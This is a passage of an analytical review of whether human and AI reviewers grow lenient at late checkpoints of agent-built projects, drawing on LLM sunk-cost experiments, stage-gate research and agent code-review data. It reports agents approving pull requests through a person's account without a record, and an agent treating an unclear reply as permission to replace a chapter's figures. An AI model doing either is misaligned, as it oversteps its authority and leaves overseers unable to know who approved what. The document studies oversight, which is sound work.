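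In the second study, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to move the money to the other one. This resembles a checkpoint review more closely, because the model had to respond to another person's plan. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 520 of 2,000 trials (26%).

| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Trials counted as support for escalation |
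|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 28 of 500 |
| Good | Move the money | 429 of 500 |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0 of 500 |
| Bad | Move the money | 63 of 500 |

The 26% figure is misleading. In 492 of the 520 trials, the vice-president wanted to move the money, so a model that agreed was not supporting escalation. In the other 28, the division had done well, so reinvesting in it wasn't escalation either. Only the third row has a plan to put more money into a failing division, and the model never agreed to it.

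The table is also hard to interpret. If it records agreement with the vice-president, the model usually supported abandoning a successful division and rarely supported abandoning a failing one, which contradicts the first study. If it records a preference for the original division, we would have to explain why the model almost never favoured a successful division that the vice-president also favoured. Even on this second reading, which makes the model look worse, it backed a failing division in only 63 of 1,000 trials.

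In every trial of the third study, two copies of the model saw their first choice fail and then exchanged three rounds of messages about how to divide the money. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one copy was a vice-president with the final say and the other was an assistant, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when the two were peers who had to decide together.

If this is right, a company that asks two agents to agree on a verdict at handoff 8 could get a much worse review than one agent would give. The agents might talk each other into continuing, as people sometimes do in meetings. But the study has serious problems. It is unclear what counted as escalation, and some of the reported figures can't be correct. The average share of the money that went to Consumer Products is reported as 0.462 with an assistant and 0.992 between peers, exactly the same as the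 two escalation rates. The average for all the trials is reported as 0.487, but the two groups were almost equal in size, so their averages would combine to about 0.73.

In the first study, a single model responsible for the first choice never escalated, if escalation means giving the failing division more than half the money. It would be surprising if adding an assistant with no authority raised the rate from zero to 46%. The difference may be a real effect of discussion, or the two studies may have counted escalation differently. The 99.2% figure is a good reason to test pairs of reviewing agents, but not yet a good estimate of how often they would approve failing work.

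In the fourth study, the model played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was declining while its rival was gaining. The character's stock options depended on the failing division, the character's job and reputation were at risk, and the character had a divorce and a child's college tuition to pay for. In 2,000 trials, the model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and it gave at least 60% in 97% of trials.

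This shows that instructions can make o4-mini favour a failing project, but not which instruction was responsible, because Barkett and colleagues changed everything at once and ran no version without the pressures. The stock options alone gave the character a financial reason to support the division, so the model may have just played a self-interested executive well. A sensible company wouldn't describe a reviewing agent this way, but it might tell the agent that it is the project's lead engineer, responsible for delivering the migration on time, which is a milder form of the same pressure.

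The most relevant of these results for the migration is that a single model with no stake in the story readily abandoned failing investments. But that model saw clear financial results showing one division doing better than the other. A reviewing agent at handoff 8 would have to decide whether a few wrong balances indicate a serious flaw, and belief inertia can have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. The agent's opinion of the project would also depend heavily on the notes earlier agents had left.

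These results may not hold for current models. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included sunk-cost problems in a broader test of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, but all three are older than o4-mini. It also combined sunk cost with three other errors of judgement, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number, so its results don't show how strong the sunk-cost effect was. Prompts meant to correct these errors reduced accuracy by 4.4%, so simply telling a reviewing agent to ignore past spending may not work and could make its judgement worse.

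One advantage of studying AI reviewers is that a company can show the same flaw to hundreds of fresh copies of a model at either handoff 4 or handoff 8, whereas a person who has seen it at handoff 4 can't review it at handoff 8 as if it were new. The company could also change the file's record of who approved the earlier stages and see whether the verdict changes.

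## What happens at late gates in product development and large projects

Companies that develop new products have put projects through scheduled reviews since the 1980s, and by the later reviews they have already spent a lot. If late reviews are less effective, these companies should have noticed. Builders of power stations and railways face the same kind of decision on a larger scale. The evidence from these fields concerns people judging people's work, so it applies to agent handoffs only by analogy, but some of it comes from real projects rather than questionnaires.

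### The stage-gate process

Many companies use the stage-gate process, which divides development into stages and puts a gate before each one. A gate is a scheduled decision to continue or end a project. Bortoluzzi's *Management of Innovation* teaches business students a version with five stages: scoping the idea, building a business case, development, testing and launch. The business case is the forecast of sales, costs and profit that justifies the project. At each gate, managers from several departments can pass the project, ask for minor or major revisions, put it on hold or reject it.

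*Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) explains that during each stage, specialists gather information and forecast how the product will perform, and managers use these forecasts at the next gate. Early stages are cheap, so a company can start many uncertain projects and end the poor ones before they become expensive. This only works if managers learn more as a project advances and are still willing to act on what they learn. In the billing migration, the review at handoff 8 is the closest equivalent to the gate before launch.

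### Sony Ericsson

In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) reviewed how the former mobile-phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated resources to its innovation projects. They found that projects could escalate even though the company used a stage-gate process meant to keep its initial commitments small.

At the early gates, uncertainty made business cases hard to disprove. It is hard to show that a phone will sell badly before anyone has designed it. Later in development, information that could disprove a case was easier to get, but people were increasingly focused on finishing the project, which discouraged them from updating the case. When somebody revised a case downwards, the project attracted more attention within the organisation, which appeared to make the company less likely to stop it.

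If the same happens with agent work, handoff 4 may be no stricter than handoff 8. The reviewer at handoff 4 might doubt the data model but, unable to prove it wrong, let the work continue until there is better evidence. By the time that evidence exists, everyone would be preparing for the switch-over, which would weaken the later review too.

An outdated forecast can lead even an unbiased reviewer to approve a project that should be stopped. Suppose the company agrees during stage 6 to sell the part of its business that uses the billing system, which cuts the value of the finished system from $150,000 to $15,000. At handoff 8, finishing would cost another $20,000, so the company should stop. But if nobody has updated the figure in the project file, finishing appears to bring in $130,000 more than it costs. A reviewer who ignores past spending and doesn't care about reaching the end would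 still approve. This differs from belief inertia, in which people read new evidence too favourably, because here the calculation leaves out the new evidence.

The finding about downward revisions is the most surprising and the hardest to interpret. Senior managers who hear that a phone will miss its sales target might assign more engineers to it, and if the extra help works, continuing is the right decision. Companies may also revise the case mainly for projects they care about, which they would already be reluctant to drop. In either case, senior managers' attention may not have impaired anyone's judgement. If it did, reporting the currency flaw at handoff 8 could make the migration less likely to be cancelled, because an executive who takes charge of rescuing a project gains a personal interest in its survival.

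Klingebiel and Esser replicated all three findings with data from a second company, so the pattern is not unique to one phone maker. Two companies are too few to show how common it is.

### Reviewers who get a new forecast at every gate

Late gates look better in experiments, perhaps because the experimenters do the updating that Sony Ericsson's staff neglected. Schmidt asked 285 business people from executive MBA programmes to decide whether to continue a hypothetical product at three stages of development. Everybody received the same poor forecasts, but Schmidt varied whether participants were responsible for starting the project, how innovative the product was, and how credible the source of the information was.

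Participants made decisions at successive gates and generally became less committed to the product as it advanced, the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about late reviewers. But by the last stage they had also seen three poor forecasts, which are stronger evidence against a product than one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the same evidence would have affected them earlier. At most, it shows that repeated bad forecasts had a stronger effect than any pull from the approaching launch.

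People were more committed to a project if they were responsible for starting it or if its product was more innovative, and neither effect diminished over the stages. The credibility of the source made no difference, which surprised Schmidt. If this is also true of flaws in agent work, asking a more respected engineer to report the currency problem wouldn't make the reviewer at handoff 8 more likely to act on it.

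*Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?* (Schmidt and Calantone, 1998) describes an experiment in which managers received targets for market share and profit, then made a go/no-go decision at each stage. Some were developing an innovative product and others a line extension, which was only slightly smaller and cheaper than the company's current models. The forecasts were the same for both products and fell further below the targets at every stage.

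Managers with the innovative product were more optimistic about its chances, more committed to it and more likely to continue. They were also more likely to let it reach the market despite the worsening forecasts. Schmidt and Calantone suggest that new products create excitement, which makes people reluctant to stop.

A more sensible reason may be that forecasts for an unfamiliar product are usually less reliable than forecasts for a new version of an old one, so a manager could justifiably give them less weight. But this reason should weaken near launch, when companies normally know more about the product. The effect of innovativeness in Schmidt's dissertation didn't weaken, so unreliable forecasts are probably not the whole explanation.

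The billing migration is like the line extension because it replaces a system that already works, and few people will be excited about a new database. On this evidence, a company would find it easier to stop the migration than to stop a project where agents were building something new to the market.

### Gates that never end a project

Robert Cooper, the McMaster University professor emeritus who created the gate process, writes that managers hold gate meetings with good intentions but rarely end a project. In many of the firms he has investigated, nobody intended to stop a project once it was under way, and the gates after the first approval were little more than progress meetings.

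Cooper says such projects get "a life of their own". His reasons include sunk-cost reasoning, but also company politics, pressure from executives, the team's enthusiasm, money already in the budget, and the lack of any procedure for ending a project. He also blames the measures companies watch. If a project is on schedule and within budget, managers continue it by default, even if changes in the business case have made it a bad investment. A billing migration could easily pass such a review at handoff 8, because agents may finish every stage on time while building on an incorrect data model.

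Cooper co-founded and used to run Stage Gate International, and he has advised firms on the process for decades. His admission that gates often fail is more credible because he has an interest in their reputation. That interest also gives him a reason to blame how companies run gates rather than the process itself, and he recommends better criteria and a productivity index. He doesn't report how many of the firms he investigated had this problem.

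One of his figures is weaker evidence than he suggests. He cites an industry estimate that only one in four projects entering development becomes a commercial success, and treats this as one right decision out of four. But the other three include projects that companies cancelled later, and a cancellation may mean that a later gate worked. In the studies Schmidt collected from the 1980s and early 1990s, about 40% of new products failed. If that was the failure rate among launched products, 25 successes from 100 projects would require about 42 launches, and companies would have ended the other 58 projects before launch. These figures are hard to reconcile with the view that companies almost never stop a project, although they come from different surveys and decades, and some of the projects may have ended because the money ran out.

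Cooper has since changed his advice. Cooper and Zhao (2026), in *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, argue that companies can't improve decisions at gates much further, and that AI now lets teams build and test prototypes in days instead of months. They want gatekeepers to ask whether there is a good reason not to proceed. If there isn't, the project gets a "Conditional Go", and the team runs quick tests to check whether the approval was right. They recognise the danger that a project will keep going regardless, and mention complaints that agile development, which divides work into short cycles, can become a "perpetual-go machine".

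Approving by default makes sense when the next stage is a test that takes few resources and someone will act on the result. The rehearsal after handoff 8 could be such a test, but no review is planned at handoff 9, so a conditional approval would in practice be final.

### Projects that companies and governments do stop

Some firms do drop projects during development. *Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) used data from the European Community Innovation Survey to compare firms that had discontinued product-innovation projects with firms that hadn't. The firms that had dropped projects ran more projects and had more varied activities. They also tended to allocate resources in a sequence of decisions, employ dedicated portfolio managers and reward staff for abandoning projects efficiently.

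Klingebiel and Rammer think that having more projects makes it easier to move people and money between them, and makes managers more aware of what else those resources could achieve. That is plausible, but part of the difference could exist even if firms with more projects were no stricter. If every project had a 10% chance of being dropped, a firm with 20 projects would have an 88% chance of dropping at least one, compared with 19% for a firm with two. The survey also doesn't show that firms dropped the right projects. *Get fat fast* raises the possibility that stage-gate reviews also eliminate projects that would have succeeded, particularly when people underestimate the workload at the start. Such a project can appear to be in trouble at a later gate when only the original plan was wrong.

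Construction is a harder test, because a half-built power station is worth very little. In *Digging in the megaproject's graveyard*, Juarez Cornelio, Sainati and Locatelli (2023) studied 30 infrastructure projects that ended during construction between 1960 and 2022. Most were megaprojects, which cost a billion dollars or more. The study used news reports, official websites, industry reports and academic publications. Its cases include the Keystone XL oil pipeline and two reactors at the Virgil C. Summer nuclear station in the United States.

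Eighteen of the 30 were nuclear power projects, so a project can be ended even after very large sunk costs. This contradicts, in at least some cases, the American executive's 1981 prediction that nobody would stop a nuclear plant once the steel and concrete were in the ground.

The causes of these endings weaken the case for late reviews. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues sorted them into six groups: social and political pressure, environmental problems, financial distress, regulation, technology, and force majeure (events beyond anyone's control). Many of these causes come from outside the project. A government that withdraws its support, or a lender that refuses more money, can end a project that its own managers would have continued. The researchers also didn't judge whether the projects should have ended, so some of the 30 may have been worth finishing.

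We also can't tell from these cases how often late rejection happens. Juarez Cornelio and colleagues selected projects because they had ended, and left out those that had stopped and later resumed. They describe one project outside their sample that survived, a new metro line in Amsterdam. Leaks through its dam walls flooded the excavation, a ground-freezing technique failed, and people living nearby had to leave their homes. Construction stopped for several months while politicians debated whether to continue. They decided they were too far into the project to end it.

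The decision in Amsterdam may still have been correct. The city was right to finish if the remaining cost was less than the value of a working metro line plus the cost of making an abandoned excavation safe.

### How an earlier mistake affects the next review

A reviewer who makes many decisions also learns from how the previous ones turned out. In *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment*, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) tested whether being wrong about one project changes how managers judge the next. They distinguish continuing a project that then fails from dropping one that would have succeeded.

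In the first study, 126 managers with authority over product development imagined reviewing an airbag sensor at the last gate before launch. They had recommended the sensor at two earlier gates, and the company had allocated €15.68 million to it. Launching it would cost another €3 million. The forecasts were below every target top management had set.

| Measure | Target | Forecast for the airbag sensor |
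|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | €500,000 | €250,000 |
| Annual sales | €30 million | €21.5 million |
| Market share | 30% | 22.5% |

Before deciding whether to continue with an airbag sensor, the managers read about a brake sensor they had supposedly reviewed. Half read that they had recommended launching it and it had failed. The others read that they had advised against it and a competitor had succeeded with a similar product. 47% of the managers recommended continuing with the airbag sensor. Managers told they had wrongly rejected the brake sensor were more willing to fund the airbag sensor, by about 1.2 points on an 11-point scale. Nickel and colleagues call this effect small to moderate.

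They regard cancelling the airbag sensor project as the right decision because the sensor missed all its targets, but a product can miss its targets and still make money. At the forecast profit of €250,000 a year, the company would need 12 years to earn back the launch cost, which is a good reason to stop. But if the forecast already includes that cost, the launch would still be profitable.

Nickel and colleagues' second study has a clearer right answer. A new adhesive had lost value since the first gate, and its net present value (the worth today of its future profits, minus costs) was now $1.17 million. The company could instead sell the technology immediately for $1.8 million. Of 176 managers, 64% recommended continuing, which would cost the company $630,000 on average. The adhesive had only reached the business-case gate, so people can be very lenient well before a project is nearly finished.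 But these managers had just named the adhesive and written a sentence promoting it, which the researchers had them do to make them feel committed.

Between their two decisions about the adhesive, the managers also decided whether to launch a self-repairing concrete, and then learned that they had chosen wrongly. Those who had dropped the concrete were again more willing to continue with the adhesive than those who had launched it, but by only 0.7 points after adjustment for attitude to risk and knowledge of the industry. Before that adjustment, the two groups barely differed. This may be partly because the managers' own choices determined their groups. People who like to launch products were more likely to launch the concrete, and would also have been more likely to continue with the adhesive whatever happened with the concrete. This could have hidden some of the effect, but the evidence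 from the second study is still weak.

Managers who expected to regret dropping the adhesive were more likely to continue, and those who expected to regret keeping it were less likely to. The type of mistake made earlier clearly changed these expectations only in some managers. Wrongly rejecting a project made managers more afraid of dropping the next one if they were strongly motivated by possible gains.

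In most companies, reviewers probably see the consequences of wrong approvals more often than those of wrong rejections, because bad products fail in public and cancelled ones have no sales record to show what they might have earned. Experience should make reviewers stricter on average. Agent work could change this, because if a reviewer rolls back the copying scripts and agents rewrite them, the company will have both versions and can easily discover that the old one was sound. A reviewer who learns that they discarded six good stages may be more lenient at the next late checkpoint.

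### What carries over to agent work

Of these findings, the wish to finish is the most likely to apply to agent projects. It doesn't depend on who does the work, and a switch-over date can occupy a company's attention as a product launch does. Outdated business cases should be less of a problem in short projects. A phone's market can change during a year of development, but the value of a billing system is unlikely to change much in a week. Knowledge about the quality of the work does change quickly, and a reviewer at handoff 8 may still rely on a risk estimate from handoff 4.

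Early gates also involve a different kind of uncertainty. Nobody can test whether customers will want a phone that doesn't exist, but an engineer can check early in the migration whether any customers pay in two currencies. An early checkpoint on agent work can therefore be stricter than an early gate if someone thinks to ask the right question. At gates, managers mostly decide whether a product is worth having. If demand is poor, redoing the development won't help, so they have to choose between continuing and giving up. When agent work has a flaw, the company usually has a third choice, a rollback, which should be easier to accept than ending the project.

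The career concerns that keep human projects going apply only partly to agent work. A product manager may lose status or a job when a product ends, but an agent has neither to lose. Companies that readily stop human projects also risk discouraging their staff. *Motivating Innovation* reports a laboratory experiment in which people who doubted their own ability often avoided innovative work when the company might end it early. Agents won't turn down the next migration because a reviewer rejected the last one, so strict checkpoints carry less of this risk. But the manager who commissioned the migration and the engineer who supervised the agents still have reputations to protect, and they may be advising the reviewer.

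Agent projects also lack some of the pressures that help end human ones. Skilled staff are scarce, so a failing product takes engineers from better ones, whose managers then have a reason to argue against it. A company can usually run more agents without taking them from another team, so fewer people gain from a rejection. An internal migration is also unlikely to attract the protesters, regulators and lenders who can stop a power station. If the reviewer at handoff 8 doesn't reject the work, there may be nobody else with both a reason and the power to do so.

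## What records of agent code review show

Code review has left a large public record of people judging work by agents, whereas gates and construction projects involve people judging other people's work. On GitHub, a site that hosts much of the world's open-source software, a person or an agent proposes a change by submitting a pull request, and reviewers comment on it. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, then either merges the pull request, which adds the change to the project, or closes it.

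Records of agent code review are direct evidence of how people review agent work. They resemble the billing migration more closely than the evidence about aeroplanes or mobile phones does, because agents did the work and people decided whether to accept it. But they rarely show how far along a project was when the reviewer decided, so they apply to late checkpoints only by analogy.

### How often maintainers reject agent work

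Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents. Maintainers merged 71% of them, but the rate ranged from 83% for OpenAI's Codex to 43% for GitHub's Copilot. Codex supplied almost two-thirds of the sample, and without it the overall rate falls to 51%. Maintainers merged 84% of changes to documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make software faster.

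*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) used the same collection of pull requests but looked only at bug fixes and left out Codex. Maintainers rejected 1,497 of 3,225 fixes (46%).

People reject a lot of agent work, but many of these rejections were not judgements about its quality. In a sample of 600 rejected pull requests, Ehsani and colleagues found 228 that had closed without any meaningful human involvement and 142 that duplicated other work. Abujadallah and colleagues examined 306 rejected fixes. They found no clear reason for 151 and traced only 53 (17%) to the implementation or to technical problems such as failed tests.

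For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests. Although a person had commented on every one, only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31% were rejected because of the project's workflow, such as when a newer change had replaced the agent's. The remaining 33% had no visible reason for rejection.

Merges are just as hard to interpret. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues read, 288 (79%) showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or corrected the code. According to *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers merged 28% of agents' pull requests almost immediately, usually for narrow changes, and accepted 69% of the rest. A quick merge may mean that the change was obviously sound or that nobody reviewed it properly.

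Escalation requires that the reviewer knew about a serious flaw. Merge records rarely show whether there was such a flaw, let alone whether the reviewer knew about it, so merge rates are not evidence for or against escalation.

### Why maintainers merge large changes less often

The pull requests that maintainers didn't merge tended to be larger. If we picked one merged and one unmerged pull request at random from the data of Ehsani and colleagues, the unmerged one would have more changed lines about 59% of the time, ignoring ties. The difference is small, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger changes were less likely to be merged for every agent.

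This seems to count against the sunk-cost account. A larger change usually takes an agent more computation to produce, and rejecting it discards more work. If accumulated work swayed maintainers, we might expect them to be least willing to reject the largest changes.

Large changes have more room for mistakes. Suppose 10% of small changes and 40% of large ones have a serious flaw. Maintainers merge every change without one and reject every flawed small change, but they are so reluctant to discard large changes that they approve half of the flawed ones. They would then merge 90% of small changes and 80% of large ones. Judged by merge rates alone, they would look stricter about large changes, even though those were the only flawed changes they approved.

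Large changes also take longer to read, and some never get a proper review. In a survey of 239 practitioners, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 2026) found that people were more willing to review an agent's pull request if it had a limited scope, a clear reason and evidence that it worked. Without these, they were more likely to put it off, pass it on or reject it. A maintainer who rejects a huge change on sight has spent no effort reviewing it, so a sunk-cost effect has had no chance to develop.

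Size is also a poor measure of how far a project has progressed. An agent's first contribution can be 5,000 lines, while the last change in the billing migration, which turns the old system off, might need only 20. Many pull requests stand alone, so rejecting one leaves all the earlier work in place. *Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) reports that linked pull requests had twice as many commits as isolated ones and took longer to review. A link in that study means only that one pull request mentions another, so it doesn't show that rejecting one would mean redoing the other.

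Finally, open-source maintainers often have nothing invested in the work. If a stranger's agent sends them an unwanted feature, they haven't paid for it and don't have to justify the waste to a manager. But Farrag notes that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. A better test would compare these two situations. If investment matters, large size should reduce the chance of merging less when the person deciding also commissioned the work than when it came from a stranger. Ehsani and colleagues compared merged with unmerged changes but didn't separate them in this way.

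Effort can also accumulate within a single pull request, as a reviewer comments and the agent revises. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that merging was associated with reviewers' engagement rather than with the number of revisions. This is mild evidence against the idea that each additional round of revision makes it harder for reviewers to reject the work. But difficult changes need more rounds and are more likely to fail, which could hide this effect.

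The same study includes a close reading of 60 pull requests. In 32 of them, the main influence on the outcome was a productive exchange in which reviewers gave specific feedback and the agent acted on it. Maintainers merged 30 of the 32. The simpler explanation is that the feedback had improved the code, though reviewers may instead have wanted to avoid wasting the effort they had put in.

### Whether human review is getting weaker

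*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tracked projects over time. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for pull requests written by people. Many teams seem to have accepted agents' work unchecked at first, then begun reviewing it about as often as people's work.

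That review was often not independent. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. By the same measure, 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. The invoking developer knows best what the agent was supposed to do, but is in much the same position as the manager who commissioned the migration, the reviewer with the most reasons to be lenient. Agent work gets more independent review than human work if we count this developer as an independent reviewer, and less if we count them as the author. Agarwal and colleagues point out that either choice is defensible, and conclude that we can't tell from such data whether human oversight is getting stronger or weaker.

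It is also unclear which reviews were human. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a financial-software startup where Manji is technical lead and agents work through people's GitHub accounts. For 71 of 263 merges into the main version of the product over two weeks, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through his account. GitHub recorded each one as an ordinary approval by Manji. He had made some of these decisions himself and left others to the agents, but he kept no record of which. If this practice is common, part of the apparent return to human review could be agents approving work in their users' names.

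*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that review is weakening. It compares the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The data cover 11,429 reviews from the first seven months of 2025. A review could end in approval, a request for changes or just a comment, so a low approval rate doesn't mean that the reviewers rejected everything else.

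| Measure | First tenth of a person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, so the agents weren't simply sending easier work.

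Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation, in which people who have approved many changes stop looking closely. Their main evidence is the fall in comments, which was largest among reviewers whose approval rates had risen most. But reviewers usually have fewer objections to changes they approve, so some of that fall would occur even if they read the code as carefully as before.

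*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up study of the same reviewers, further weakens the case for habituation. It confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how varied, specific or useful the comments were. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the average length was about 18 words at both the start and the end. This is what we would expect if the agents were making fewer mistakes, but neither study measured the quality of the code.

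The two research groups disagree less than they appear to, because Agarwal and colleagues measured whether anyone reviewed a merged change, while Yu and colleagues measured what reviewers decided. If a company used to merge 50 of every 100 agent changes without review and now merges only 14, the 36 that are now reviewed could all be getting a quick approval from a tired reviewer. The periods they studied also barely overlap, because the reviews that Yu and colleagues studied end in July 2025, around when the share of unreviewed merges began to fall.

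Neither trend shows what changes over the stages of a project. A person's hundredth review might be of the first change in a new project. If someone reviews for only one project, their experience grows as the project progresses, so accumulated work could explain part of the rise in approvals. But most open-source projects continue for as long as people maintain them, so reviewers have little reason to feel that the end is near.

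### Other reasons for a lax late approval

If a company's reviewers approved more flawed work at handoff 8 than at handoff 4, and the difference in rework costs didn't justify it, escalation would be only one possible cause. The reviewers might also have had too little time, trusted the agents too much, or not understood the code.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 69% thought line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. In VentureBeat's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and managers by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored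 the LeadDev survey and gains if companies believe their human reviewers are overloaded. But the academic survey had no such sponsor, and its results are similar.

Lack of time can weaken a review without making it shorter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that people don't use more methods of checking when an agent wrote the code, but they choose different methods and distribute their effort differently. It warns that checking whether an agent's claims are true may leave less attention for judging the design. The reviewer at handoff 8 could spend the whole afternoon confirming that the tests ran and never consider how many currencies a customer can have.

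Growing trust would explain much of what Yu and colleagues observed. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, they approved agents' work about ten percentage points more often than people's, because approvals of agents' work had risen while approvals of human work in the same projects had fallen. A shortage of time would probably have made reviewers more lenient about both. However, the comparison pools all reviews by month, so changes in who was reviewing could explain some of the shift.

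A reviewer who has seen an agent do 50 tasks well has good reason to trust its work on the next one. That trust becomes a problem when the reviewer extends it to a different kind of work, for example by assuming that an agent that has written reliable customer pages can also design a data model.

Reviewers' poor understanding of the changes may be the most common of these difficulties. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% found it hard to review changes that were large or covered many files, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. Only 26% of LeadDev's respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones, and 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail. 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of a system. The last figure is the most worrying for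 a late checkpoint, because the reviewer at handoff 8 has eight stages to understand.

The result most relevant to escalation comes from the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved agent-generated code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The reviewer at handoff 8 might likewise keep doubtful work rather than replace it.

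However, the reason they gave was the time a rewrite would take, which a sensible reviewer should consider because it still lies ahead. Not understanding some code is also different from knowing that it has a serious flaw, and the survey had no question about whether the code came early or late in a project. So the result fits a combination of poor understanding and slow rewrites at least as well as it fits a sunk-cost effect.

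Developers discard a lot of agents' code as they work, but half of this sample had at some point kept code they didn't fully understand because replacing it seemed too slow. This counts against the view that agent work takes too little effort to produce for anyone to protect it. The statement they responded to didn't say who would rewrite the code, though, so they may have been thinking of doing it by hand.

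The same answers offer some support for the time explanation. People were more likely to say they approved such code if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing other work, or if they felt pressure to keep up with others. Both correlations are weak (0.24 and 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match). Wu and colleagues also relied on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and kept only 203 of 583 submissions after screening out duplicates, rushed answers and suspected bots.

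### How to tell these explanations from escalation

Each explanation predicts something that escalation doesn't.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What escalation predicts instead |
|---|---|---|
| Limited time | Approvals rise when the reviewer is busy, at early and late reviews alike | Late approvals stay high even when the reviewer has plenty of time |
| Growing trust | The reviewer stays lenient when the same agents start a new project | The reviewer becomes strict again when a new project starts |
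| Poor understanding | The reviewer can't describe the flaw, and rejects the work once somebody explains it | The reviewer can describe the flaw and approves anyway |

Existing records may be enough to run the test for trust. If a person reviewed agents' work in two projects one after the other, we could compare their last reviews in the first project with their first reviews in the second. A steady, high approval rate would suggest trust or habit, while a sharp fall would suggest that something about the first project had made the reviewer lenient, although people are also more careful with code they haven't seen before. Yu and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but they found that people who reviewed several agents became more approving of Codex, Copilot and Devin by similar amounts (9 to 10 percentage points). This suggests that the change wasn't a response to one agent's improvement,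 though the analysis covered only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

Testing whether reviewers understood a flaw takes more than a merge record. Suppose 100 reviewers each list the project's main risks before giving a verdict on the one-currency data model at handoff 8. If 60 approve it and 35 of those 60 never mentioned currencies, those 35 missed the flaw or didn't grasp its importance, so clearer documentation could help them. Only the other 25 could be cases of escalation, and some of them may have judged correctly that a rollback would cost more than the flaw.

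These causes can also work together. A late review usually covers more code, so it takes longer and is harder to understand, even for a reviewer who is willing to discard work. A company that saw approvals rise between handoffs 4 and 8 might blame escalation when its reviewer had only one afternoon for each review. Giving the reviewer more time for the larger review would show whether lack of time was the cause.

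### One reviewer through successive stages

The most useful study would follow one person through every checkpoint of an agent project and record what they knew, what they decided and what they would have lost by rolling back. No published study appears to have done this, but a few come close.

Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, examined nine pieces of work, which they call features, from seven of their own projects with Claude Code. The features included software, revisions of technical books and the paper itself. Their process has six stages: a decision about what to build, a specification, a plan, a task list, the work itself and an archive. A user has to approve the result of each stage before the next one begins. Abdo and Brom designed the process and were its only users, so the same two people gave approvals throughout. They don't report how often they rejected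 something at each stage, and only four of the nine features reached the last stage.

In these records, an AI reviewer's first reading reported a defect serious enough to block progress in 14 of 16 documents from the four planning stages, but in only one of four from the last two stages. This difference is not clear evidence of late leniency, because the reviewer was checking different kinds of document against different lists of defects, and it may be easier to find fault with a specification than with a log of completed work. A study of human reviewers would have the same problem unless it showed them the same flaw at each stage.

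In one of the book projects, the agent took an unclear reply as permission to replace the figures in a chapter. Abdo and Brom objected afterward and had it restore the originals. So they did reject finished work, though it was only one chapter's figures.

The other incident occurred while the agents were working on the paper. A file-syncing program altered some files, which triggered a check that stopped the work. Abdo and Brom told the agent to resume and not to ask them at each step. When the program triggered the check again, work continued under the same instruction. This was a reasonable response to a false alarm, but it shows another way late checks can become less effective. Rather than having too much to lose, people may stop paying attention to a check because its earlier warnings didn't matter.

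*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a single operator who used an agent to change 189 files in a 717,000-line program. The operator confirmed the scope, skimmed the specification and decided when to stop refining it. The agent then wrote the code, and the operator applied it without inspection because reviewing so many connected changes line by line was unrealistic. In the final phase, the agent checked its work 17 times. The operator could accept the result or stop once two checks in a row had found nothing. The same person made decisions at successive stages of the project, but once the code existed, those decisions were about when to finish checking it. We can't tell from this case whether the operator would have found it hard to throw the code away.

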